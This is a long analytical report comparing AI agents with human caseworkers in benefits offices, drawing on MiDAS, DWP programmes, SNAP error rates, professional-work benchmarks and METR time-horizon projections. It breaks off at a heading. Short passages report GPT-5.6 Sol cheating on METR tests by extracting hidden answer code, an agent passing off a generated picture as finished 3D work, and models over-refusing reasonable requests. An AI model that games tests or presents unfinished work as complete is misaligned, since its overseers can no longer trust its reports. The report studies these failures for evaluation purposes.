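The best-known warning comes from Michigan's unemployment agency. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, a rule-based program rather than a language model, which compared claimants' records with employers' to find discrepancies that might mean fraud. When MiDAS found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used, and it could treat a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back with penalties of up to four times the amount, and collected the money from wages and tax refunds.

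The agency stopped issuing fully automated findings in 2015. A later state review covered about 40,000 findings that the software had made alone, and about 85 percent of them were wrong. Staff had taken some part in roughly 22,600 others, and 44 percent of those were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the difference in error rates doesn't measure how many errors the staff caught, but their involvement clearly did not make the findings reliable. MiDAS also had no category for cases it could not settle, so it turned discrepancies that a phone call might have explained into accusations.

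An office can measure *c* by adding a few decisions with known errors to each reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer corrects. It can also have reviewers decide a random sample of claims before they see the system's answer, which shows what they would have done without it. Both methods take staff time, and the second uses up some of the saving that justified the system.

### How agencies divide the work

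The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) mostly uses AI to choose which cases people look at. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that in November 2026 DWP confirmed it was testing a machine learning model that picks claims for Targeted Case Reviews. These reviews check whether people are getting the right amount of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. According to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, a review can find that the payment is too high, too low or fraudulent. DWP says its staff will always make the decision.

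A month earlier, a minister had told an MP that DWP doesn't use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", in an answer published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). Both statements can be true, because a review is not a fraud investigation, but the distinction may matter little to a claimant who has to send in months of documents. The MP also asked how many AI referrals were upheld and how they were spread across protected groups, but the answer contained no figures on either.

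The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at York Law School, found that only 21 percent of reviews identify a payment error, so about four in five reviewed claimants go through the process unnecessarily. That figure doesn't measure the new model, which could improve on the reviews so far. To find out whether it does, DWP would need to compare the claims the model picks with claims picked at random.

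DWP lacked such a comparison for its older model for advances, which are early payments to new Universal Credit claimants. It told MPs that over three years its staff had rejected about 7,000 requests that the model identified as high-risk, which directly saved less than £5 million. It also said it had no formal programme of random checks to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent, so nobody can work out what share of the fraud the model missed. If staff knew that the model had flagged a request, their rejections are also weak evidence that the model was right.

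The selection of cases can be unfair even when people make every final decision. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that DWP's own analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model referred. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says that the model scores almost a million requests a year, which makes this a large-scale example of the shared-error problem.

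GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions* describes a tool that DWP uses for one step in deciding claims for a sickness benefit, matching the medical conditions on them. By DWP's figures, the tool is right 87 percent of the time and has processed more than 780,000 cases since July 2020, saving 42,500 hours. If that rate held for all of those cases, about 100,000 matches were wrong. The time saved is just over three minutes per case, and a careful check of the match could easily take that long. DWP says that staff don't simply accept the result, but it doesn't say how many wrong matches they correct.

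A model can also identify people who need help. DWP has one that finds child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* (2026) repeats DWP's estimate that the model keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears. A false alarm here probably means an unnecessary phone call rather than a demand for documents, so an office can accept many more false alarms from this model than from one that selects people for review.

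The US Social Security Administration is more willing to talk about agents. According to MeriTalk, its chief AI officer, Brian Peltier, said in June 2026 that agents were ready for use in government if agencies governed and tested them properly. He warned that agents can do unexpected things and said agencies should keep sampling the agents' work after launch, which is also how an office would estimate selective risk. His example of AI already in use was a more modest tool, a chatbot that answers staff questions about policy and links to the source document. Employees still decide what to do with its answers.

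State unemployment offices vary more in how they use AI. Colorado's tool only suggested questions. In Kansas, machines now decide some claims and staff concentrate on those that need human judgement, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026), which draws on a report by the news site Route Fifty. The worked example divides the work the same way, but the article doesn't report what share of claims the machines decide or how often they are wrong. It does report that Kansas has cut training for new employees from eight weeks to two. Simpler software probably explains much of that cut, but new employees will start on the hard claims if the machines handle the easy ones.

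## Current systems compared with sharp human generalists

Whether a system that gets 5 percent of its decisions wrong is an improvement depends on how often people get the same decisions wrong. American food assistance has some of the best figures on this, because states have to check a sample of their own cases every month.

### How often offices get it wrong

Between them, the states review about 50,000 SNAP case files a year, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviews about half of those again, according to FOX 5 New York's *USDA*. The main result is the payment error rate:

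payment error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) ÷ total benefits paid

The national SNAP payment error rate was 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025 (USDA, 2026). According to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *USDA Releases Annual SNAP Payment Error Rates for FY 2024* (2025), the rate was 10.93 percent the year before and does not measure fraud.

The rate also counts dollars rather than cases, so it doesn't measure how many decisions were wrong. An independent dashboard by leppekja, *Do states accurately determine eligibility and benefits?*, explains that the rate ignores small mistakes (up to $57 in 2025) and leaves out people whom the office wrongly refused. The share of cases with a mistake is probably higher than the rate, since many mistakes affect only part of a household's benefit. If the average wrong payment were off by a third, for example, nearly a third of payments would be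 wrong.

A separate measure, the case and procedural error rate, covers cases where the office refused, suspended or ended benefits. It counts both wrong decisions and right decisions that the office reached or announced improperly, for instance in an unclear notice. Magesh and colleagues cite this measure when they write that 44 percent of SNAP denials are incorrect, so the true share of people wrongly refused must be lower, perhaps much lower.

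The state figures for 2024 support this reading. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* lists procedural rates of 18.40 percent for Idaho, 42.76 percent for Colorado and 82.30 percent for Georgia. Georgia's caseworkers are very unlikely to have misjudged four in five refusals, but one faulty form letter could cause that many errors. Maryland's procedural rate was only 26.89 percent, although its payment error rate of 13.64 percent was worse than the national rate. New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* lists the two measures separately, along with timeliness.

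An office comparing an AI system with people needs to use the same measure for both. A system that refused exactly the same households as Georgia's caseworkers but always sent the right letter might greatly reduce the procedural error rate without deciding any case better.

The 20 to 40 percent figure for federal workers' compensation is less well supported. Magesh and colleagues attribute it to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. Their citation combines the title of a 2008 report on improper payments with a report number from 2001, so it is unclear which report the estimate comes from. Either way, the estimate is at least 18 years old and may describe payments rather than decisions.

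Nobody has a record of the correct decisions on disability benefit applications, so some of the best evidence concerns disagreement among examiners. In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand (2013) matched American applications to the examiners who handled them. They estimated that about 23 percent of applicants were marginal, meaning that a stricter examiner would have refused them and a more lenient one would have accepted them. Unless the law allowed both outcomes for these applicants, at least some examiners must have been wrong, though the estimate doesn't show which ones.

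Magesh and colleagues call such variation "benefits roulette". The Colorado caseworkers in their own trial differed too much for a comparison between two separate groups to be informative, so each one worked both with and without the tool.

Ordinary practice also gets worse when caseloads rise. During the pandemic, the share of unemployment payments that arrived on time fell from 90 to 52 percent. In 2017, injured veterans waited five to seven years for a final decision on appeal, and an estimated 7 percent died before they got one. An AI system could do better without being especially capable, because an office can run more copies of it when claims surge.

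### What a sharp generalist adds

Psychologists have long studied how much general reasoning, a sharp generalist's main strength, helps at work. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) gave what became the standard figure, a correlation of 0.51 between general mental ability and job performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

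It included a large correction, because employers mostly hire the better applicants, and a study of only the people they hired understates how much ability matters among everyone who applied. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) lowered the estimate to 0.31, arguing that earlier researchers had corrected too much. In 2024 Sackett and another group of colleagues, using only studies from this century, estimated 0.22.

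Suppose a new caseworker reasons better than about 98 percent of applicants, which puts her two standard deviations above the average. Her expected job performance, also in standard deviations above the average, is twice the correlation between reasoning ability and performance. If that correlation is 0.51, she would be expected to do better than about 85 percent of people in the job. The figure falls to 73 percent if the correlation is 0.31, and to 67 percent if it is 0.22. Most of these studies used supervisors' ratings, which reflect punctuality and pleasantness as well as correct decisions, so ability may matter more for the decisions than these correlations suggest. Even so, a sharp generalist seems to be only a moderately better caseworker than average, and working in a calm office rather than a swamped one may make just as much difference.

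These correlations can't be applied to language models, whose abilities are far less even than people's. People who are good at one kind of reasoning tend to be good at others, and anyone who could solve research-level mathematics problems could presumably learn ordinary business software in a week. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6 Astra solves 97.6 percent of a set of such problems but scores 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests workflows in that kind of software.

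Schmidt and Hunter thought ability mattered mainly because brighter people learn the job faster. There is a lot to learn: Kansas's old eight-week course for new unemployment staff could cover only the beginning, and the Californian adjudicator still called himself new after 17 years. A sharp generalist straight out of training may therefore be no better than a current AI system at some tasks. After two years of handling claims, the same person could be much better, while the system would be the same unless somebody had changed it.

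### Learning on the job

Suppose the care worker's nursing home answers three more claims that year by writing that staffing met all requirements. By the fourth, the caseworker asks for the payroll records straight away. Nobody taught her this, and she may not remember when she started.

A language model doesn't pick up habits this way. Its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output, stay fixed while the office uses it. The model will treat the fourth claim as it treated the first unless it is given information from the earlier ones.

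The most direct method is to put the earlier material into the model's context, which has become much more practical. Colorado's labour and employment code, at nearly 400,000 words, is roughly 530,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. In one of OpenAI's tests, a very long conversation contains eight similar requests, and the model must find the answer to a particular one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 96.3 percent on conversations of about half a million to a million tokens, compared with 73.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

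Astra could therefore have the whole code in its context for every claim. At the standard price of $10 per million input tokens, that would cost about $5 each time, before any discount for text the system has already processed. But the test specifies which request the model should look for, whereas nothing in the care worker's file points to the relevant ruling, which is about a town maintenance worker who filed a grievance.

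Astra can also keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. Earlier models in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, instead summarised a long session whenever their context filled up, and each summary could lose a detail. OpenAI introduced the notes and search as an experimental feature for programming, but an agent handling a month-long claim needs the same ability.

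Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 results give some idea of how much information notes can leave out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent when it relied on notes of its own choosing, and 99.9 percent when the harness preserved its internal reasoning state between requests and compressed long conversations. The higher-scoring run cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other.

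A public office can't simply choose the better method, though. Staff can read and correct notes, and a claimant can ask for them on appeal. ARC Prize describes the preserved state as opaque, so neither the care worker nor her caseworker could check it for mistakes about her.

Retrieval means searching a store of past cases and adding the most relevant ones to the context. It adds less text than loading everything, but the results depend on the search. A search for "night shift" and "staffing" will bring up cases from other nursing homes. The maintenance worker's case is relevant because both he or she and the care worker stayed on while complaining, but the two cases share almost no words. Modern systems also search by meaning, which helps, but the agent still has to realise that acquiescence is the issue before it can search for it.

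Only retraining changes the model itself. Colorado's question-drafting model learned from 46,000 examples, while in the experiment on exceptions, about 50 answers with explanations made a model noticeably more flexible. Retraining can teach habits that nobody has written down as rules, if they show up in the examples. A caseworker can learn from one appeal that went badly and do better the next day, but retraining happens in batches, and an office has to collect the cases, remove the bad decisions, train the model and test it again.

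### Whether the workarounds are enough

If the notes used in these workarounds are good enough, it hardly matters that the model's weights never change. Much of what an experienced caseworker knows can be written down, such as which rulings matter, which employers give vague answers and which questions get useful replies. Colorado's caseworkers already kept some of this knowledge in their question banks. An office of AI agents could also share it instantly. Once one agent has noted that a nursing home answers staffing questions without numbers, every other agent can request the payroll records the next morning, whereas a human office might take months to pass the tip around.

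However, the model has to decide what to record about a case whose point it may have missed. If it records that the care worker "quit because of night work", better storage won't help. Wrong lessons also spread as quickly as right ones. And experience includes a sense of what is unusual, which people acquire from thousands of cases they couldn't list. A model can read a thousand old files before handling a new claim, but it has to read them again for the next one or rely on a summary.

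Offices often learn nothing from a wrong refusal because the claimant doesn't appeal, which is a problem for both human caseworkers and AI agents. A caseworker still picks up some information from a phone call or a colleague's reaction, but an agent will miss it unless the office records it.

Both Astra results come from tests in which the model works through one conversation or one environment. They are good evidence that it can retain and use information within a task, but weak evidence that it would handle its five-hundredth claim better than its first. A direct test would give an agent 500 old claims in order, reveal the outcome of each appeal at the point when it originally arrived, and compare accuracy on the first and last hundred claims. To rule out easier claims as the cause of any improvement, the researchers would have to mix easy and hard claims evenly and run a second agent without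 any memory. If the agent improved as quickly as a new caseworker, its fixed weights would matter much less.

The workarounds are probably already enough for undisputed layoffs, because the rules contain nearly everything there is to learn. It is unclear whether the workarounds are enough for disputed quits, and that depends largely on whether people can put their expertise into words.

### A model trained on case managers' reasoning

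One project tried to do this with case managers in a programme that diverts people from prison. Chicago Booth's *The Best Experts May Be People-Assisted Machines* describes FLAME, the system that Bingxuan Li, Pengyi Shi and Amy Ward developed. Ordinary prediction models use the recorded facts about a defendant, such as employment status and criminal history. A case manager also connects these facts. For example, someone who has lost both a job and a home may be struggling with something that isn't recorded in either entry.

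The researchers wrote 40 reasoning templates based on what experts told them. They used a language model to generate 3,000 synthetic cases from the templates, then trained the model further on those cases. The trained model inferred new candidates' main difficulties and risks from their data, and a prediction model used these inferences alongside the recorded facts to assess the risk of reoffending. Its accuracy was about 75 percent, compared with 45 to 60 percent for traditional machine-learning models.

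An experienced colleague could perhaps explain forty templates to a newcomer in a few afternoons. If the templates account for most of the gain, a useful part of case managers' expertise can be written down with little effort, though the templates capture only what experts say they do, which may differ from what they actually do. The article compares FLAME with older software and doesn't report how often case managers would have been right about the same people, so FLAME may be more accurate than they are, about as accurate or much less accurate.

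Zhiqiang Zhang, Shi and Ward simulated human review of admissions to Illinois's diversion programme. An algorithm ranked candidates by how much the public stood to save by admitting each one, and simulated reviewers, who never made mistakes, checked some of its decisions. Review helped most where the algorithm was uncertain. But when a reviewer correctly removed a candidate, the place went to the next person on the list, which was a mistake if the algorithm had misranked that person too. A housing office with a waiting list could have the same problem, but an unemployment office wouldn't, because paying one claimant doesn't use up another's place.

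### Comparisons with professionals

Two benchmarks compare AI output directly with work by paid professionals, and they produce very different results. In GDPval, which OpenAI built, experts judged GPT-5.5's work to be as good as or better than a professional's 84.9 percent of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, the same model produced work as good as a professional's on 6.3 percent of projects.

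For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) recruited people from 44 occupations with at least four years' experience and an average of 14. The recruits wrote tasks based on real requests and did the work themselves. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the professional's result with a model's, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they preferred or called it a tie.

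Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses jobs that freelancers had already done for clients. Three evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as satisfying the brief at least as well. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written by professionals | 240 past freelance projects |
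| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| GPT-5.5 as good as the professional | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Highest score among those reported | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

The GDPval scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, which also gives 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The index scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index came out, and the top score rose more than sixfold in less than a year.

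Both benchmarks count work as a success if it is as good as the professional's, so differences in scoring explain little of the gap. Project length doesn't seem to explain it either. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on the projects that had taken people longest, although Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, had earlier thought that longer projects were part of the reason for low scores on the index. On OSWorld 2.0, success did fall with length. The results differ perhaps because hours spent on a 3D model reflect fiddly details more than a long chain of dependent steps.

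The kind of work is a better explanation. The index includes only projects that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, so most involve images, sound or design, where models are weaker than with text. The agents' early successes included writing reports and retrieving data, which are closer to office work. The software also mattered. The first tests gave agents an hour and few suitable programs, while the latest give them up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications.

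GDPval is therefore the better guide of the two for a benefits office, which deals mainly in text. But its government section covers compliance officers, social workers, administrative services managers, police supervisors and recreation workers. None of these is a benefits caseworker, although some compliance officers examine applications for licences and permits. Government accounts for 150 of the 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and the overall score doesn't show how models did on those. Brand and Burnham describe one task that comes closer, in which a government service representative answers an email about a retirement savings plan for federal employees. The model can look up the plan online and only has to write the reply.

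An expert's preference is also a poor measure of whether a legal decision is correct. An expert who doesn't check the payroll figures might prefer a polished letter that refuses the care worker to a clumsy one that correctly pays her. Win rates also don't measure how serious the losing results' faults are. An office could accept the 15 percent of GPT-5.5's results that lost if they were merely less tidy, but not if they misstated the law.

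The biggest omission in both benchmarks is that the model never has to question anybody, because all the necessary information is in the task or on the web. The Remote Labor Index specifically excludes projects that need direct contact with the client. An agent could therefore score 100 percent on both without showing that it can ask people relevant questions, such as why the care worker left.

APEX-Agents, a third benchmark that Brand and Burnham review, does require the agent to find the right documents. Its tasks come from banking, consulting and corporate law, and the folders contain half-finished work for other clients. In one task, the agent has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law, with files on other countries' privacy laws mixed in. This is quite similar to applying a rule to a messy file. The best score in February 2026 was 30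 percent, but the developers had deliberately made the tasks hard, and several generations of models have appeared since.

### How newer models are likely to do

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives no GDPval score. For current models, the main source is Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which has models do the GDPval tasks and compares their results with each other. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a rating of 1866. Meta's Muse Wonder Full and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro were within ten points of it, less than the margin of error.

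These ratings don't include human work, so they can't be converted into a win rate against professionals. But GPT-5.5 isn't in the top 15, so the leaders would probably score above 84.9 percent on the original test. Newer models don't always do better. On the previous version, Artificial Analysis (2026) found Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol's work would win about 56 percent of direct comparisons. Astra may have stopped checking its work too early, since it took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45.

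Having models judge models can also mislead. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it so that its average agreed with human evaluators on older models. When the judge assessed two newer models, it accepted far too much:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

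It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. So an office could reasonably use such a judge to choose between two products, but could badly overestimate how many claims the chosen product gets right.

In one of GPT-5.5's projects, a client wanted a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture from an image generator and a crude, unfinished 3D model. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have accepted the work. A decision letter could mislead in the same way if it gave confident reasons about staffing without payroll records to support them.

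Having a second agent check the work can improve it before anyone judges it. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own results, and it got better results by having a critic agent inspect the files and send them back for correction. But the critic's approval doesn't prove that a client or an appeal judge would agree.

### Each step compared

No trial appears to have compared an AI system with sharp generalists on whole cases, from intake to closure. Existing comparisons all cover either part of a case or a different kind of work.

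Unemployment offices already have most of what such a trial needs. State and federal quality teams review a random sample of decisions every quarter, according to Magesh and colleagues. An office could randomly assign incoming claims to an agent or to recently trained staff with a reasonable caseload, and let both question the parties. The quality team could then review the files without knowing who handled them. The office would need roughly 430 claims in each group to reliably distinguish an error rate of 5 percent from one of 10 percent. A person would have to approve the agent's decisions before they took effect, but the quality team could review the decisions as they stood before approval.

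Until somebody runs that trial, the comparison has to be pieced together step by step. In the table, "behind" and "ahead" describe AI systems relative to a sharp generalist.

| Step | AI systems | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | Unmeasured on forms, probably behind on unfamiliar screens | The best model in the form-reading test got every field right on 82.8 percent of clean forms, but no people read the same forms. On one test of screens, people found the right target 96.9 percent of the time and the best model 32.4 percent. |
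| Finding missing facts | Behind in Colorado, unmeasured for the best current models | Reviewers preferred caseworkers' unaided questions to those of a small 2024 model. Public Benefits Bench has no human score. OpenAI says that Astra asks when an answer could change the result, but gives no figures on claims. |
| Applying rules | Ahead on short legal questions with a clear answer, unmeasured on whole claims | In *Silicon Formalism*, GPT-5 was right every time and federal judges 52 percent of the time, on versions of one dispute. |
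| Recognising exceptions | Behind as of mid-2025, unmeasured since | Models refused reasonable requests that most members of the public would have granted. The public may be more lenient than trained caseworkers. |
| Planning and finishing | Behind | The best agent fully completed 44 percent of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. In *Read and Ignore*, mostly older models often left obvious work undone. |
| Referring a case to someone else | Unmeasured | Recent agents are better at recognising their own errors on routine tasks than on open-ended ones, but nobody has compared them with caseworkers deciding when to ask a supervisor. |

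## How soon the gap might close

Some of the systems in that table already have better successors, so the comparison will keep changing. The best-known measure of how fast AI systems are improving comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR tests models on software tasks, not benefit claims, but its figures allow a rough estimate of when a system might be as reliable as an office needs.

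### Measuring tasks in human time

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to do the task as fast as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results to estimate its time horizon.

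The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't add separate tasks together. It would count a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so 700 undisputed layoffs at ten minutes each are still ten-minute tasks. The care worker's claim took 23 days in the invented timetable, but perhaps an hour or two of work.

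The professionals METR timed were new to each task, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would be faster. The measure is therefore better for comparing AI with a sharp generalist just out of training than with a veteran.

The curve has this form:

p(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*50)^*b*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h*50 is the 50% horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, *h*80, and the two together determine *b*. At the 80% horizon, (*h*80 ÷ *h*50)^*b* must equal 0.25, so:

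*b* = ln 4 ÷ ln(*h*50 ÷ *h*80)

An agent with a large *b* completes nearly all tasks shorter than its horizon and almost none that are longer. If *b* is small, the agent sometimes succeeds at very long tasks but also occasionally fails at short ones. A benefits office should want a large *b*, because most of its cases are short and it needs to get nearly all of them right.

### From half the time to nearly always

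METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Treating the 16 hours as exact gives:

*b* = ln 4 ÷ ln(16 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 0.84

The curve can then be rearranged to give the task length for any success rate *p*:

*t* = *h*50 × ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)^(1/*b*)

| Success rate | Task length for Claude Mythos Preview |
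|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 95% | about 30 minutes |
| 99% | about 4 minutes |

So a model that can do two days' work half the time is 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about four minutes.

The horizon would have to grow about 14-fold, or 3.85 doublings, to reach one hour at 99 percent success. If it doubles every four months, that would take about 15 months, to roughly the summer of 2027. One hour at 95 percent needed only one doubling, so at that rate it arrived in the summer of 2026. An office that accepts a 5 percent error rate instead of 1 percent therefore reaches the one-hour mark nearly a year earlier.

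This illustration goes well beyond the data, all of which concern software. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace.

The estimate is also very sensitive to the shape of the curve. METR's interval for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. With the 80% horizon held at 3 hours 6 minutes, the wait for one hour at 99 percent is about 7 months at the low end and 32 months at the high end. Oddly, the better 50% result gives the later date. If the 80% horizon stays fixed, a longer 50% horizon means a flatter curve, and a flatter curve means more failures on short tasks. (In reality the two horizons would probably rise or fall together, so this isn't a proper confidence interval.)

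Results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, show how unreliable the far end of the curve is. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives it a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. From these figures, *b* is about 0.58 and the 99% horizon is about seven seconds. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, only a few months before METR tested Mythos Preview. Going from seven seconds to four minutes would take five doublings, and it is hard to believe that reliability improved that fast. METR expanded its test suite in between, which may explain some of the jump, but most of it probably comes from extrapolating to a part of the curve that METR hardly measured.

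### How fast the horizon is growing

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates that the horizon has more recently grown about tenfold a year, or one doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

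The estimate depends heavily on the assumed doubling rate. The 3.85 doublings in the Mythos calculation take 14 months at the newer rate and 27 months at the older one.

During 2026 the best models began to exceed what the test could measure. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, so METR could barely set an upper limit on a model's ability. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

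METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considers neither figure reliable. An office that judged agents by how many claims they closed could see the same behaviour, because agents can close claims faster if they don't decide them properly.

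METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information as reporting that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand but plausible, since a 16-hour horizon in the spring that doubled every four months would have reached about 40 hours by early September, when Astra came out.

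The pace of progress may be rising. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a METR study of Anthropic estimating that the company's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. If horizons began doubling every two months, the wait in the Mythos calculation would fall to under eight months. But Anthropic had some of the key findings redacted, so outsiders can't check the analysis. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

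### Whether the trend carries over to messy work

Unlike a long software task, the care worker's claim has no clear specification, and no program can check the result. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin uses METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones to argue that we can learn almost nothing about real work from the horizon. In METR's tasks, nobody else is involved, few resources are scarce and mistakes rarely have consequences. In a benefits case, the nursing home has its own interests, and a claim closed by mistake can leave someone without rent money.

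Witkin is right that the horizon can't be read as a length of office work, but its growth rate may still be informative. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other kinds of task, including using a computer and driving a car, though with less robust data. METR reports similar exponential trends in these domains but very different horizon lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

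If agents' time horizon on disputed claims is ten times shorter than on software tasks but also doubles every four months, it is 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months, behind. That would move the projected date from the summer of 2027 to the summer of 2028. A horizon a hundred times shorter would move it to late 2029.

METR's November results suggest that judgement lags behind. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check success immediately.

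Software can check some parts of casework, such as the arithmetic, the deadlines and whether a payment went out. It can't easily tell whether a question to the nursing home was a good one, and the result of an appeal arrives months later, if anyone appeals. AI may therefore improve much faster at clerical work than at fact-finding.

### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

The best evidence on messy work comes from AI companies' own staff. In September 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents completed the tasks its researchers gave them. In his post *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam read those figures as flat while METR's chart was climbing steeply.

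OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October, success by AI agents doubled on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and nearly tripled on tasks of four to eight hours. But Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that some of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

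Naam now estimates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on real tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an allowance for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Projections based on METR's benchmark give task lengths 33 times greater for OpenAI and 41 times greater for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's task length at that success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted, so the gap between his estimate and the forecasts is widening.

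METR's curve can help reconcile the two accounts. The last two rows of this table show it fitted to OpenAI's percentages, assuming the typical task took 2.8 hours in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
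| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the implied 80% horizon hardly changed. On these figures, OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

Each curve is based on two points, and both 80% horizons lie well outside the range of the data, so the calculation has the same weakness as the one for Mythos Preview. Still, it agrees with Naam's figure for October. It also describes the outcome that would most disappoint a benefits office, which has little use for an agent that sometimes completes a day's work but still gets one short claim in five wrong.

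The kind of task made a large difference too. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent that involved launching one, and 25 percent that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Watching for a deadline or a missing document is more like monitoring a training run than the other two. AI research is also harder than most casework, so the figures may understate what agents could do with routine claims.

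### Forecasts and what they predict

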